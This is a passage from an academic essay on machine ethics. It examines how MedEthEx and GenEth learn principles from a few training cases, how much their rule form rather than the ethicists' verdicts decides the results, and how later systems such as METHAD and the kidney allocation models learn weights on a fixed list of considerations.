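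The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases show the source of the trouble. The antibiotic case has twice as much harm and benefit at stake as the chemotherapy case. Its autonomy differential is only 50% larger, at 3 instead of 2, because the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Yet autonomy outweighs harm and benefit in the antibiotic case and not in the chemotherapy case. Fixed weights cannot produce both results, because a 50% increase on one side cannot reverse the outcome when the other side has doubled.

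But this depends on the number chosen for full autonomy. The order of MedEthEx's two scores for accepting a refusal, 1 and 2, makes sense, but nothing in the definitions shows that they should differ by one point. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy would fit the four training cases and reproduce MedEthEx's verdicts in all 18 cases.

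When the refusal is fully autonomous, for example, autonomy contributes 3 × 9 = 27 points in favour of accepting, while severe harm and a significant benefit together contribute only 4 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 24 in favour of trying again. When the refusal is not fully autonomous, autonomy contributes 6 points. Either some harm or a significant benefit outweighs it with 8 points, but a small benefit contributes only 4. Raising the score for full autonomy from 2 to 4 is enough to fit only the four training cases.

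We could also keep the original scale, use weights of 2, 1 and 10, and add a constant bonus of 17 points for trying again. This reproduces all 18 verdicts too, but it is harder to justify because the bonus favours one action for a reason unrelated to the three duties.

The proof is correct, but it concerns duties measured on one particular scale, so it does not show that the moral relationship between harm, benefit and autonomy is too complicated for weights. GenEth's driving example gives even less reason to abandon them. The verdicts in all six cases that Anderson and Anderson use fit weights of 2 each for staying in lane and preventing imminent harm, and 1 each for preventing collisions, respecting the driver's autonomy and keeping within the speed limit.

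The better argument for lower bounds is that they make the choice of scale less important. If full autonomy scored 8 instead of 2, MedEthEx's four clauses, unchanged, would give the same 18 verdicts. A designer who uses weights has to get the distances between the numbers right, while one who uses lower bounds mostly needs to get their order right for this dilemma.

Anderson and Anderson also wanted a rule whose results could be explained. A user can find the clause that made an action preferable and trace it to the training case behind it. They rejected support vector machines, a statistical method that can handle complicated relationships, because the resulting models have almost no explanatory power. They also tried decision trees on the driving cases, but the extracted rule covered fewer new cases and was harder to understand than their own.

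These are good reasons to give up weights, but doing so has a drawback that the Andersons overlook. They write that a principle can define a transitive relation, so that a machine could sort any list of actions from best to worst. A weighted sum guarantees such an ordering because it gives every action a single score, but lower bounds do not.

MedEthEx's rule can rank actions in a circle, as it does with the following three, which are equal on beneficence. Forcing a treatment on a patient prevents severe harm but seriously violates autonomy (2 and –2). A compromise is neutral on both (0 and 0). Leaving the patient alone leads to severe harm but fully respects autonomy (–2 and 2). Under clause 3 of the rule, force is preferable to the compromise, and the compromise is preferable to leaving the patient alone. But under clause 1, leaving the patient alone is preferable to force.

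This problem never arises in MedEthEx, because its dilemma has only two actions and forced treatment is not one of them. It might arise for a robot that has to choose among many actions, and the robot's designers would have to check each learned rule for circles or add a requirement that excludes them.

### Features that change direction

Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind both forms. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticises the idea that moral factors combine like weights on a scale. On that view, an act's moral status depends on the sum of what the factors contribute, and each factor contributes independently, so the other factors present can't change the strength or direction of its contribution.

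Philosophers often rely on this picture when they compare cases. In a pair of cases from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin, and another man, who had planned to do the same, watches his cousin drown in an accident and does nothing. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan objects that a difference that doesn't matter in this pair may matter in others, because its importance may depend on the other features of the case.

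The same objection applies to any attempt to learn a duty's direction from a single verdict, as with the duty to stay in lane in the driving cases.

Jonathan Dancy takes the criticism further. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature counting for an action in one case may count against it in another. According to *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, he also argues that no general principle can fully capture how morally relevant factors interact. If that is right, this is a problem for learned principles as well as programmed ones.

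MedEthEx's rule can handle part of this because it is not additive, and the strength of one duty can depend on another. A significant benefit is enough to justify trying again when the refusal is not fully autonomous, but makes no difference when it is.

Inequality may be a feature of this kind. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses Derek Parfit's example in which extra people come into existence with lives worth living, but are worse off than those who already exist. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature, yet says it doesn't make the outcome worse. Even if we take this to mean that inequality loses all its force here, a monotone rule could accommodate it.

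A monotone rule cannot accommodate a reversal. Suppose a prison governor has a spare concert ticket to give to one of two guards, and only one of them would enjoy the music. It seems better to give it to that guard. Now suppose the governor has to choose one of the same guards to carry out a harsh punishment. The prisoner would suffer equally either way, but one guard would enjoy the suffering and the other would not. Here it seems better to choose the guard who would not enjoy it.

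If the actions differ only in pleasure, the better action's pleasure differential is 2 in the concert case and –2 in the punishment case. These verdicts contradict each other under any rule that uses only the differentials. GenEth would detect the contradiction and prompt the ethicist to explain it.

Adding suffering as a feature does not help, although it is the obvious explanation for why the punishment case differs from the concert case. The prisoner suffers to the same degree whichever guard the governor chooses, so the differential for suffering is 0, as it is in the concert case. By subtracting one action from the other, the program removes the circumstance that distinguishes the cases. Allowing upper bounds in the rule wouldn't help either.

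### Can the feature be split?

A natural reply is to replace pleasure with two features. Pleasure taken in someone's suffering carries a duty to minimise it, and all other pleasure carries a duty to maximise it. The better action then has a positive differential in both cases, so a monotone rule fits them easily. Ross drew a similar line by excluding from beneficence the pleasure people get from a desire to inflict pain.

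The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this strategy in a more general form. When happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, he says that what matters is whether people get what they deserve, rather than concluding that the value of happiness depends on character. He sees additivity more as a constraint on how to think about value than as a hypothesis that examples could refute, so he thinks someone whose list of basic values turns out not to be additive should revise the list.

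Anderson and Anderson make the related claim that principles require "no higher order relationships between features". They call other factors that matter in ethics, such as time and probability, "meta-features", which affect the values of features and belong in another part of the system. Cruelty could be treated the same way, so that the program receives a negative number for pleasure whenever the pleasure is cruel.

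Splitting works well for the two guards, but it can fit *any* set of verdicts. An ethicist could give every case its own feature, such as "being the right choice in the concert case". The rule would be monotone and match every verdict, but it would give no guidance about a new case. A split is useful only if people can recognise the new features, such as "pleasure in someone's suffering", without already knowing which action is right. They could not recognise "pleasure of the kind that counts in favour" in this way.

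A useful split may also need further splits. Someone who sees their attacker go to prison may feel relief and satisfaction, which is a kind of pleasure in another person's suffering. An ethicist may not want to count that against the prison sentence. They could add another feature for satisfaction at a just punishment, but they would then have to decide how to treat a punishment that is just but excessive. Dancy would expect these exceptions to continue without end, while Schwarz would expect them to lead to a better list of basic values.

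I don't think a few examples can show whether either expectation is right for ethics as a whole, but the answer matters less in a narrow field.

In MedEthEx's dilemma, harm, benefit and autonomy rarely switch between counting for an action and counting against it, and the exceptions may be few enough to list. A rule for a household robot or a general adviser would have far more exceptions.

Splitting also moves moral judgement out of the learned rule. Whoever enters the case must decide whether a guard's pleasure is cruel, and the program receives the result as a number. If the system uses a meta-feature, a programmer must write the instruction that makes cruel pleasure negative. In both cases the rule keeps its form because a person has dealt with the interaction before learning starts.

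### Why every learner needs assumptions

The Andersons needed a learner with some assumptions, for reasons the computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained in his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell used "bias" for anything, apart from consistency with the training cases, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. Without bias, a program can repeat the verdicts it has received but has no basis for a verdict on any new case.

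Suppose MedEthEx allowed all 262,144 sets of verdicts on its dilemma's 18 cases and treated them equally. Four training cases would leave 14 undecided, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets would still fit. For any one of those 14 cases, the verdict would be "accept" in exactly 8,192 of the remaining sets and "try again" in the other 8,192, so the training cases would give the program no information about it. The same would be true after 17 training cases, when two sets would remain, one with each verdict on the last case.

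If the rule is monotone, the verdict on one case settles nine. In the antibiotic case, the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and accepting it is right even though severe harm and a significant benefit are at stake. Accepting must then also be right in the eight other fully autonomous cases, where less is at stake. This inference depends on the assumption of monotonicity, which the verdict itself does not support.

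Neural networks also contain assumptions, but these are harder to see. Luthra describes an experiment by the philosopher Marcello Guarini to test Dancy's idea that people can make moral judgements without principles. Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases of killing or allowing to die, without giving it any moral rules. The network gave plausible answers to many new cases, including cases of suicide, which were not in the training set.

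However, the network classified a revenge killing that saved many innocent lives as acceptable, while the students whose judgements Guarini used as the standard considered it unacceptable. None of the training cases had combined a motive with a consequence. After Guarini added six that did, the network got this case right. A freer form can learn how features interact, but it may need cases that show the interaction.

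Before training began, Guarini also decided that each case would consist of a person who acts, an action, a person affected and a motive or consequence, so the network could not take account of a promise or a patient's state of mind. Guarini also chose the network's structure and training method, which influenced how it generalised. Luthra adds that the network's answers agreed with the principle that killing always contributes to an act's wrongness, even though the network never used such a principle.

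The fixed form of rule in MedEthEx and GenEth is not enough to make them top-down. Every program that learns has some built-in structure, including Guarini's network, so if that were enough, all of them would be top-down and the term would not distinguish between them. It matters more whether the built-in assumptions have moral content and whether they settle questions that ethicists disagree about.

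Monotonicity has moral content because it implies that a duty never switches from counting for an action to counting against it. When a patient refuses treatment, few ethicists would object to most of what monotonicity excludes, and it is compatible both with accepting every refusal and with challenging every refusal that puts something at stake. For pleasure, it commits the rule to one side of a real philosophical dispute, unless someone has already separated good kinds of pleasure from bad ones. So the same form can be a modest aid to learning in one field and a substantial piece of moral theory in another.

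## What the training cases settle

The form of MedEthEx's rule allows 155 different sets of verdicts on its 18 cases. After four training cases, the program had reached one of them. We can trace the training run to see how much of that result came from the ethicists' verdicts and how much from the program's search method.

### The four patients

In each training case, a competent adult has refused a treatment. Anderson and colleagues took the correct answers from their team's ethicist and from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose book *Deciding for Others* discusses similar cases.

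- **Antibiotic.** A patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic is almost certain to cure it. He refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. His decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it.
- **Virus.** A drug could relieve some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. The patient refuses because he has heard false rumours that the drug is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the drug would do so little good that the doctor should accept it anyway.
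- **Chemotherapy.** A patient with incurable cancer could live a few months longer, relatively free of pain. He refuses because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again, because he will die sooner without treatment and might later regret refusing it.
- **Surgery.** A very large noncancerous growth on a patient's face has led to repeated rejection and damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he believes that being an outcast is his lot in life. The doctor thinks that depression explains the refusal and that surgery could transform his life, so the doctor should try again.

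MedEthEx receives none of this, only the scores for each action and the verdict. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order:

| Case | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Try again | Accept | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic | Severe | Significant | Yes | (2, 2, –1) | (–2, –2, 2) | Accept |
| Virus | None | Some | No | (0, 1, –1) | (0, –1, 1) | Accept |
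| Chemotherapy | Some | Some | No | (1, 1, –1) | (–1, –1, 1) | Try again |
| Surgery | None | Significant | No | (0, 2, –1) | (0, –2, 1) | Try again |

Trying again always scores –1 for autonomy, because it questions the patient's wishes without overriding them.

### How the search builds the rule

Each case gives the program a positive example and a negative one. The positive example lists the differentials of the better action over the worse one, and the negative example reverses their signs. In the chemotherapy case, the positive example is (2, 2, –2) and the negative example is (–2, –2, 2).

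The search starts from the most general rule possible, under which every action is preferable to every other. This rule covers the negative examples as well as the positive ones, so it recommends both actions in every case. The program then adds clauses and tightens them as little as possible until no negative example satisfies any of them. Anderson and colleagues describe the result as the least specific principle that fits the cases seen so far.

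The search is simple enough to do by hand. It starts with a clause that has no lower bounds. The clause must cover the chemotherapy case, with differentials of (2, 2, –2), and exclude the negative example from the antibiotic case, (4, 4, –3). The negative example scores higher on both harm and benefit, so any lower bound on either duty that excluded it would also exclude the chemotherapy case. That leaves autonomy, where the lowest bound that works is –2.

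The negative example from the virus case, (0, 2, –2), is next. It has the same benefit and autonomy values as the chemotherapy case, so only a bound on harm can separate them, and the lowest that does so is 1. This bound also excludes the other two negative examples, whose harm differentials are both below 1. No example requires a bound on benefit, so the clause doesn't have one.

The same procedure gives a clause for each of the other cases:

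| Case | Differentials of the better action | Clause | Other cases it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic | (–4, –4, 3) | Autonomy at least 3 | 8 |
| Virus | (0, –2, 2) | Nonmaleficence at least –1, beneficence at least –3, autonomy at least –1 | 1 |
| Chemotherapy | (2, 2, –2) | Nonmaleficence at least 1, autonomy at least –2 | 5 |
| Surgery | (0, 4, –2) | Beneficence at least 3, autonomy at least –2 | 0 |

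These are the four clauses that Anderson and colleagues published. Each case has only one most general clause that excludes all the negative examples, so the order of the cases doesn't matter. Under these clauses, the recommendation is to try again when the refusal is not fully autonomous and either any harm or a significant benefit is at stake. Seven of the 18 cases meet these conditions.

The team presented MedEthEx at an AAAI conference the same year, with five training cases instead of four. The verdict on the extra case follows from one of the others by monotonicity, so it added no information.

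### Twelve answers that follow and two that don't

In Philosophy Now, the Andersons report that the principle gives the correct answer in the remaining 14 cases. The four verdicts and a monotone rule already determined most of these answers, so the 14 cases are a weaker test than they appear to be.

The antibiotic verdict settles the eight other fully autonomous cases. One of these is the Andersons' own example in Philosophy Now, in which a patient, again for religious reasons, refuses an antibiotic that would prevent complications unlikely to be severe. The virus verdict settles the case in which the refusal is not fully autonomous but neither harm nor benefit is at stake. The chemotherapy verdict settles three cases with more harm, more benefit or both. The surgery verdict adds nothing beyond its own case. Together, the four verdicts settle 12 of the 14 remaining cases.

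In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and no benefit is at stake, but one involves some harm and the other severe harm. Suppose a patient refuses tablets because she believes a false rumour, and the tablets would prevent a mild complication but not otherwise improve her life. None of the four verdicts determines whether the doctor should try again.

A monotone rule can recommend accepting the refusal in both of these cases, trying again in both, or trying again only when the harm is severe. The four verdicts therefore reduce the 155 possibilities to these three, and the program's preference for general clauses determines which one it learns. The clause from the chemotherapy case has no bound on benefit, so it recommends trying again in both cases. A program that kept every clause as narrow as its training case would have given no answer in either.

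The virus and chemotherapy cases differ only in harm, and adding some harm changes the verdict from "accept" to "try again". The program's clause in effect generalizes from this pair, treating harm as sufficient for "try again" whatever the benefit. But some benefit was at stake for both patients, so perhaps the harm was enough only in combination with it. Kagan warned about inferring that a difference matters everywhere because it matters in one pair of cases.

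Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this feature of the search. They call the way a clause can extend beyond its training case "somewhat speculative" and note that other sets of clauses would also cover all the positive cases. They argue that the program can treat its extension as correct until it meets a counterexample, and then revise the clause. This is reasonable for a program that keeps receiving new cases. But they illustrate the argument with the clause from the virus case, and only the extension of the chemotherapy clause changes any of the 18 answers.

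Hooker and Kim (2018) also miss this in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, where they object to the Andersons' reliance on moral intuition. They describe the system as looking for a principle that covers the choices assumed to be correct in all possible cases. If MedEthEx had received a verdict on every case, all its answers would have come from those verdicts, but it received only four, and two of its answers came from its search for a principle.

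We can count how many possibilities remain after each step and how many bits each step contributes:

| Step | Sets of verdicts left | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before anything is fixed | 262,144 | – |
| Form of the rule | 155 | 10.72 |
| Antibiotic verdict | 19 | 3.03 |
| Virus verdict | 16 | 0.25 |
| Chemotherapy verdict | 6 | 1.42 |
| Surgery verdict | 3 | 1.00 |
| Preference for general clauses | 1 | 1.58 |

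The four verdicts together contribute about 5.7 bits. Entering them in a different order would change their individual shares but not the total. The form of the rule contributes the most by far, and it leaves 155 possibilities. The verdicts account for nearly four-fifths of the choice among those, and the search preference accounts for the rest.

### Does the rule support Ross on harm?

Anderson and colleagues present the learned principle as support for Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The rule does weigh them this way, since when a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, some harm is enough to justify trying again, but some loss of benefit is not. It would have been impressive if the program had found this asymmetry in the verdicts, because it would have derived a general ethical claim from judgements about particular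 patients.

But the asymmetry isn't in the four verdicts. The three possibilities they leave open differ on exactly this point:

| Some harm, no benefit | Severe harm, no benefit | Which counts for more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try again | Try again | Harm (the learned rule) |
| Accept | Try again | Neither |
| Accept | Accept | Benefit |

Under the symmetric rule, harm and benefit each count as 0, 1 or 2, and the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the total is at least 2. The virus case has a total of 1, so the doctor should accept the refusal. The chemotherapy and surgery cases each have a total of 2, so the doctor should try again. The refusal in the antibiotic case is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. All four answers match the verdicts.

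An ethicist who believes in this symmetric rule could lead MedEthEx to opposite conclusions while answering truthfully each time. If she entered the Andersons' four cases, the program would learn that harm counts for more than benefit, but it would learn the reverse if she entered the same cases with harm and benefit swapped.

The Andersons could reply that the program's guess was right. They accept "try again" as the correct answer in every case where the rule recommends it, including the one with some harm and no benefit. Their judgement in that case, together with the verdict in the virus case, supports ranking harm above benefit. But this evidence comes from their judgement about the extra case, which they could have made without a learning program. The correct guess is also weak evidence that the method can discover principles, since there were only three possibilities. Under one of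 them, a doctor should say nothing more to a patient whose false belief was about to cause severe harm, and few people would find that plausible.

A later system shows that this gap is easy to overlook. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) built a moral reasoner with hand-set weights of 0.74 for nonmaleficence, 0.52 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy, plus a rule that adds 2 points to accepting a fully autonomous refusal. They weighted harm above benefit because, in the principle MedEthEx had learned, any harm justifies a challenge, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe. They tested the reasoner on six cases based on Buchanan and Brock's analysis, including the four training cases, and its answers matched the experts' on all six.

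Their formula nevertheless disagrees with MedEthEx when some harm but no benefit is at stake. On their scale, which runs from –1 to 1, trying again scores –0.5 for autonomy and 0.5 for preventing some harm. This totals –0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.74 = –0.13, while accepting totals 0.13, so the reasoner accepts the refusal. The formula agrees with MedEthEx in the other 17 cases. Pontier and Hoorn's system therefore follows the symmetric rule in all 18 cases, even though they set out to give harm priority. Their tests could not reveal this because none of the six cases involved harm without benefit.

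### What counts as harm

The Andersons' asymmetry may also differ from the one Ross had in mind. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross summarises nonmaleficence as "not injuring others" and calls it more stringent than beneficence, which he bases on the fact that we can make other people's condition better. His examples are that we should not generally kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another.

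The harm in MedEthEx's dilemma comes from the patient's illness. A doctor who accepts a refusal fails to prevent that harm but injures nobody. On Ross's division, preventing it looks more like beneficence, because it leaves the patient better off. The Andersons' wording in Philosophy Now covers such cases by attributing to Ross the view that causing harm *or allowing it* is worse than not helping, which is a broader claim than the one in Ross's passage. The learned rule is that preventing harm matters more than providing other benefits. That may well be true, but a person could accept it and still reject Ross's view about injuring people.

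Someone also has to distinguish preventing harm from providing a benefit before training begins. The distinction matters a lot in the chemotherapy case, where Anderson and colleagues count "dying sooner" as some harm and the lost chance of a somewhat longer life as some lost benefit, which seems to count the same few months twice.

If the ethicist had counted the months only as harm, the case would have had some harm and no benefit at stake. The verdict "try again" would then have settled both open cases, so the four verdicts together would have determined all 18 answers. The priority of harm would really have come from the verdicts. If the ethicist had counted them only as some benefit, the case would have had the same numbers as the virus case but the opposite verdict, and no rule could have fitted both.

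The same patient and the same verdict could therefore have supported the priority of harm, left it open or produced a contradiction, depending on which two numbers someone entered. A similar question applies to the virus case, where the Andersons treat relief from symptoms as a benefit, but a patient with a fever might reasonably call it the prevention of harm.

### What happens if one verdict changes

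None of this means that the verdicts are decorative. Anderson and colleagues do not report what MedEthEx would have learned from different answers, but we can repeat the search by hand, changing one verdict at a time:

| Changed verdict | When the new rule recommends trying again | Answers that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic: try again | Any harm or a significant benefit is at stake, even if the refusal is fully autonomous | 7 |
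| Virus: try again | The refusal is not fully autonomous, but in three of these cases the rule also recommends accepting | – |
| Chemotherapy: accept | The refusal is not fully autonomous and a significant benefit is at stake | 4 |
| Surgery: accept | The refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake | 1 |

Reversing the antibiotic verdict changes the learned rule the most. In the original run, the negative example from that verdict forced the clauses for chemotherapy and surgery to include a bound on autonomy. Without it, both bounds disappear, and the program learns a rule in which the patient's autonomy never changes the answer. The new rule challenges most fully autonomous refusals, all of which the original rule respects.

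People might also dispute this verdict. Pontier and Hoorn suspect that most lay people would question a refusal of life-saving medication, and don't think doing so would be inhuman. They also ask whether the patient in the antibiotic case is free from external pressure, such as from a religious leader. If he isn't, his refusal is not fully autonomous, and the learned rule would recommend trying again. A disagreement about his freedom would therefore change the advice without changing the rule.

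Changing the antibiotic verdict would also increase the number of rules consistent with monotonicity and the four verdicts from three to 36, so the choice of rule would depend far more on the search preference. How much the cases settle therefore depends on the verdicts as well as on which cases the ethicist enters.

The other changes show how far the program generalises from a single answer. If the verdict in the chemotherapy case is changed to accepting the refusal, harm drops out of the rule. The program would then recommend accepting a refusal that rests on a false belief and leads to severe harm, unless a significant benefit was also at stake. The changed verdict doesn't imply this, because it concerns a patient with only some harm at stake, and a monotone rule could still recommend trying again when the harm is severe. The Andersons intend ethicists to correct such problems by entering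 more cases, but this works only if someone notices the problem.

Changing the virus verdict exposes a different weakness. The most general clause for that case then covers both actions when the refusal is not fully autonomous and no benefit is at stake, so the rule ranks each action above the other. An automatic consistency check would catch this, but the ethicist would then have to supply another case. With the original verdicts, the search happens to produce a consistent rule for all 18 cases, but its preference for generality does not guarantee consistency.

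### Why four cases were enough

Anderson and colleagues cite MedEthEx's need for only four training cases as support for their approach. It needed so few partly because the form of the rule had left only 155 possibilities. Even so, four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations, so if we fix four cases in advance and treat the 155 possibilities as equally likely, we should expect about ten or more to remain on average, whereas MedEthEx had only three left.

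The difference comes mostly from the antibiotic case, where only 19 of the 155 possible sets of verdicts include "accept". Of the fully autonomous cases, this is the one where the patient stands to lose the most if the health worker accepts the decision. Anderson and colleagues justify their verdict with the general principle that a health worker must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision, even a mistaken one, because it concerns the patient's own body. Anyone who holds this principle already knows the answer in all nine fully autonomous cases.

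Entering the extreme case is therefore a convenient way to enter the whole principle, because monotonicity then determines the other eight answers. The verdict looks like a judgement about one patient, but it provides more than half of the information that the four verdicts contribute. For this part of the rule, learning from a case differs little from programming a principle.

The other three verdicts look more like the bottom-up learning the Andersons describe. The reasons for them refer to how much good or harm is at stake for a particular patient, and no principle stated in advance sets how much is enough to justify another attempt. The contrast between the virus and surgery cases puts that threshold between some benefit and a significant one, and a different pair of answers would have put it somewhere else.

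The selection of cases still matters. If the ethicist answers according to the learned rule, only 126 of the 3,060 ways to choose four cases from 18, about 4%, would settle as many answers as the Andersons' four did. Exactly one would settle all 18. It keeps the antibiotic, virus and surgery cases and replaces chemotherapy with a case in which some harm but no benefit is at stake.

Choosing good examples is legitimate, but to choose them well an ethicist needs a rough idea of where the answer changes from "accept" to "try again", which is a large part of what the program is supposed to learn. In a field with more duties, where nobody has that idea, four well-placed cases would be much harder to find.

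A program could do some of this work by selecting cases for the ethicist to judge. After the four training cases, MedEthEx could have listed the three remaining possibilities and shown the ethicist the case of the patient who refuses the tablets because of a false rumour. The answer "try again" would have left one possibility, and "accept" would have left two. With this fifth verdict, the ethicist would have decided whether harm takes priority over benefit, rather than leaving that choice to the program.

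## Later systems that learn weights on a fixed list

MedEthEx learned its rule from four cases. Since then, researchers have trained related systems on dozens of cases, on tens of thousands of survey answers and, in one project, on 15 million decisions. They have also used learning methods far more flexible than W.D.'s weights or MedEthEx's lower bounds. Most of these systems still start with a list of considerations that people drew up, so we can see the advantages and disadvantages of such a list when there is more data to learn from.

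Four projects show the range of this later work. Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, an advisory system for hospitals (*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022). Cousins, Keswani and colleagues modelled how individuals choose between kidney patients (*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, 2025). Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths analysed the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars (*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, 2019). Baum, Dargasz and colleagues designed an agent that learns which reasons take priority over others (*Acting for the Right Reasons*, 2024).

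| System | Fixed in advance | Learned | Who judges | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METHAD | Three medical principles, 20 facts about a case, and which of them affect each other | The strength and sign of each link | Textbooks and clinical ethicists | 69 cases |
| Kidney models | Four or five facts about each patient | How much each value of each fact counts | The person whose choices the model predicts | 55 people, up to 600 answers each |
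| Moral Machine models | 20 kinds of character, plus swerving and illegal crossing | A weight for each | The public | 15.2 million decisions |
| Reason-learning agent | The facts it can notice and the logic for combining reasons | The reasons and their order | A "moral judge" | No test results in the 2024 paper |

### METHAD: a network of medical principles

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, while METHAD covers many, including abortion, consent by minors, advance directives, demands for futile treatment, and decisions to withdraw treatment. For each case, METHAD gives a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

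Like the Andersons, Meier and colleagues took beneficence, nonmaleficence and respect for autonomy from Beauchamp and Childress. They left out justice because countries disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. They also chose 20 facts for the user to enter, based on what clinical ethics committees usually discuss. These include the patient's capacity to decide, the likely gain in life expectancy, and how well an advance directive fits the situation.

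METHAD combines these facts in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named nodes joined by weighted links. Some nodes stand for facts, some for principles, and one for the recommendation. At each step, every node multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the link between them, then adds up the results. An S-shaped function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. METHAD repeats this process until the nodes' values settle.

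A small map with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment. Capacity feeds into autonomy with a weight of 3, while autonomy and benefit feed into "treat" with weights of –4 and 3. The S-shaped function is f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the patient has full capacity (1), autonomy is f(3) = 0.95. With a benefit of 0.9, the value of "treat" is f(3 × 0.9 – 4 × 0.95) = f(–1.1) = 0.25, so the recommendation is not to treat. If the patient has no capacity (0), autonomy falls to f(0) = 0.5 and the value of "treat" rises to f(0.7) = 0.67, so the recommendation is to treat.

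METHAD's real map has 21 nodes and 54 links. The ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to include and which to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps the ones whose recommendations come closest to the correct answers. It combines these into new sets, occasionally changes a weight at random, and repeats until the results stop improving. It finds the sign of each weight as well as its size, so METHAD can learn whether a consideration counts for or against something, which MedEthEx's designers had settled in advance.

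The correct answers came from seven published collections of cases. Where a collection gave no answer, the team's ethicists entered the decision they thought an ethics committee would most likely reach.

Meier and colleagues trained the map on two-thirds of the 69 cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this with three different splits. On the training cases, its output differed from the correct answer by 0.11 on average and was on the same side as the correct answer in 92% of cases. On the test cases, the average difference was 0.23 and the agreement was 75%, or about 52 of 69. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 65% to 85%. They also added slightly altered copies of cases to the data. If a split ever put a case in one set and its copy in the other, the 75% would be too high.

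Many different maps would probably have fitted each training set about equally well, because each set had only about 46 original cases for 54 weights. METHAD has more data than MedEthEx, but its form is so much less constrained that its cases probably determine a smaller share of the result.

The freer form also explains a mistake that METHAD makes and MedEthEx does not. When a competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion, METHAD's support for treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. In many training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had gone together with treatment, and the map did not capture that autonomy can override this pattern. MedEthEx avoids the mistake because its form extended a single verdict, on the antibiotic, to every fully autonomous refusal.

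METHAD's task was harder, though. In MedEthEx's dilemma the patient always refuses treatment, so greater capacity always counts against pressing on with it. In some of METHAD's cases the patient asks for treatment, and greater capacity then counts in favour of it. A single link from capacity to the recommendation cannot represent both effects, so the map has to use other nodes to calculate whether to follow the patient's wishes.

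Meier and colleagues dealt with the mistake by adding variations of cases in which autonomy determines the answer. Agreement on new cases of refusal was 92%, the highest of any category. This is a reasonable repair, but the designers knew which answer they wanted and added examples to get it. Writing a rule to respect competent refusals would have been more reliable.

The fixed list also limits what METHAD can learn. Meier and colleagues give the example of a map with no input for a loss in quality of life. It would learn to recommend any treatment that extended life enough, even one that caused excruciating pain. Their actual list may have a similar gap, because METHAD assesses only the individual patient, while disagreements about abortion are often about the moral status of the fetus. Its recommendations agreed with the ethicists' in 68% of new cases about pregnancy, abortion and the beginning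 of life, compared with 83% of those about withholding or withdrawing treatment. The first group has only eight cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Asking the public for the list

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) object to starting from principles like Beauchamp and Childress's. They count such lists as top-down and think concepts such as justice and autonomy are too vague to program. In their view, the biggest problem is that someone has to choose the principles, and it is hard to justify one set over another.

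Their alternative is to ask the public. In their test case, two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. Researchers ask people which features of a patient should affect the choice and which should not. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the edited list with new participants. They then ask people to choose between two patients when some features favor one patient and some favor the other. A learning program works out from each person's choices how much each feature counts for that person.

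In early surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People were divided over criminal records and dependents.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method a hybrid, but add that "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate. "Hybrid" better describes the program that learns the weights, because it receives a finished list, as MedEthEx did, and cannot add to it. The list now comes mainly from the public instead of a textbook, which may make it more legitimate, but it constrains the program in the same way.

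These systems usually learn the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for predicting choices between two options. It scores each patient with a weighted sum, as W.D. does with actions. The chance of choosing patient A over patient B is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73%, whereas in W.D. even a small lead makes the choice certain.

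### Weights that change from day to day

A method like this assumes that a person has weights to find. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed only the order of the patients and features. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, people almost never changed their answers. On three controversial pairs, about 13% of a person's answers went against their usual choice. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

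People changed their answers most often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these cases were hard to decide. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

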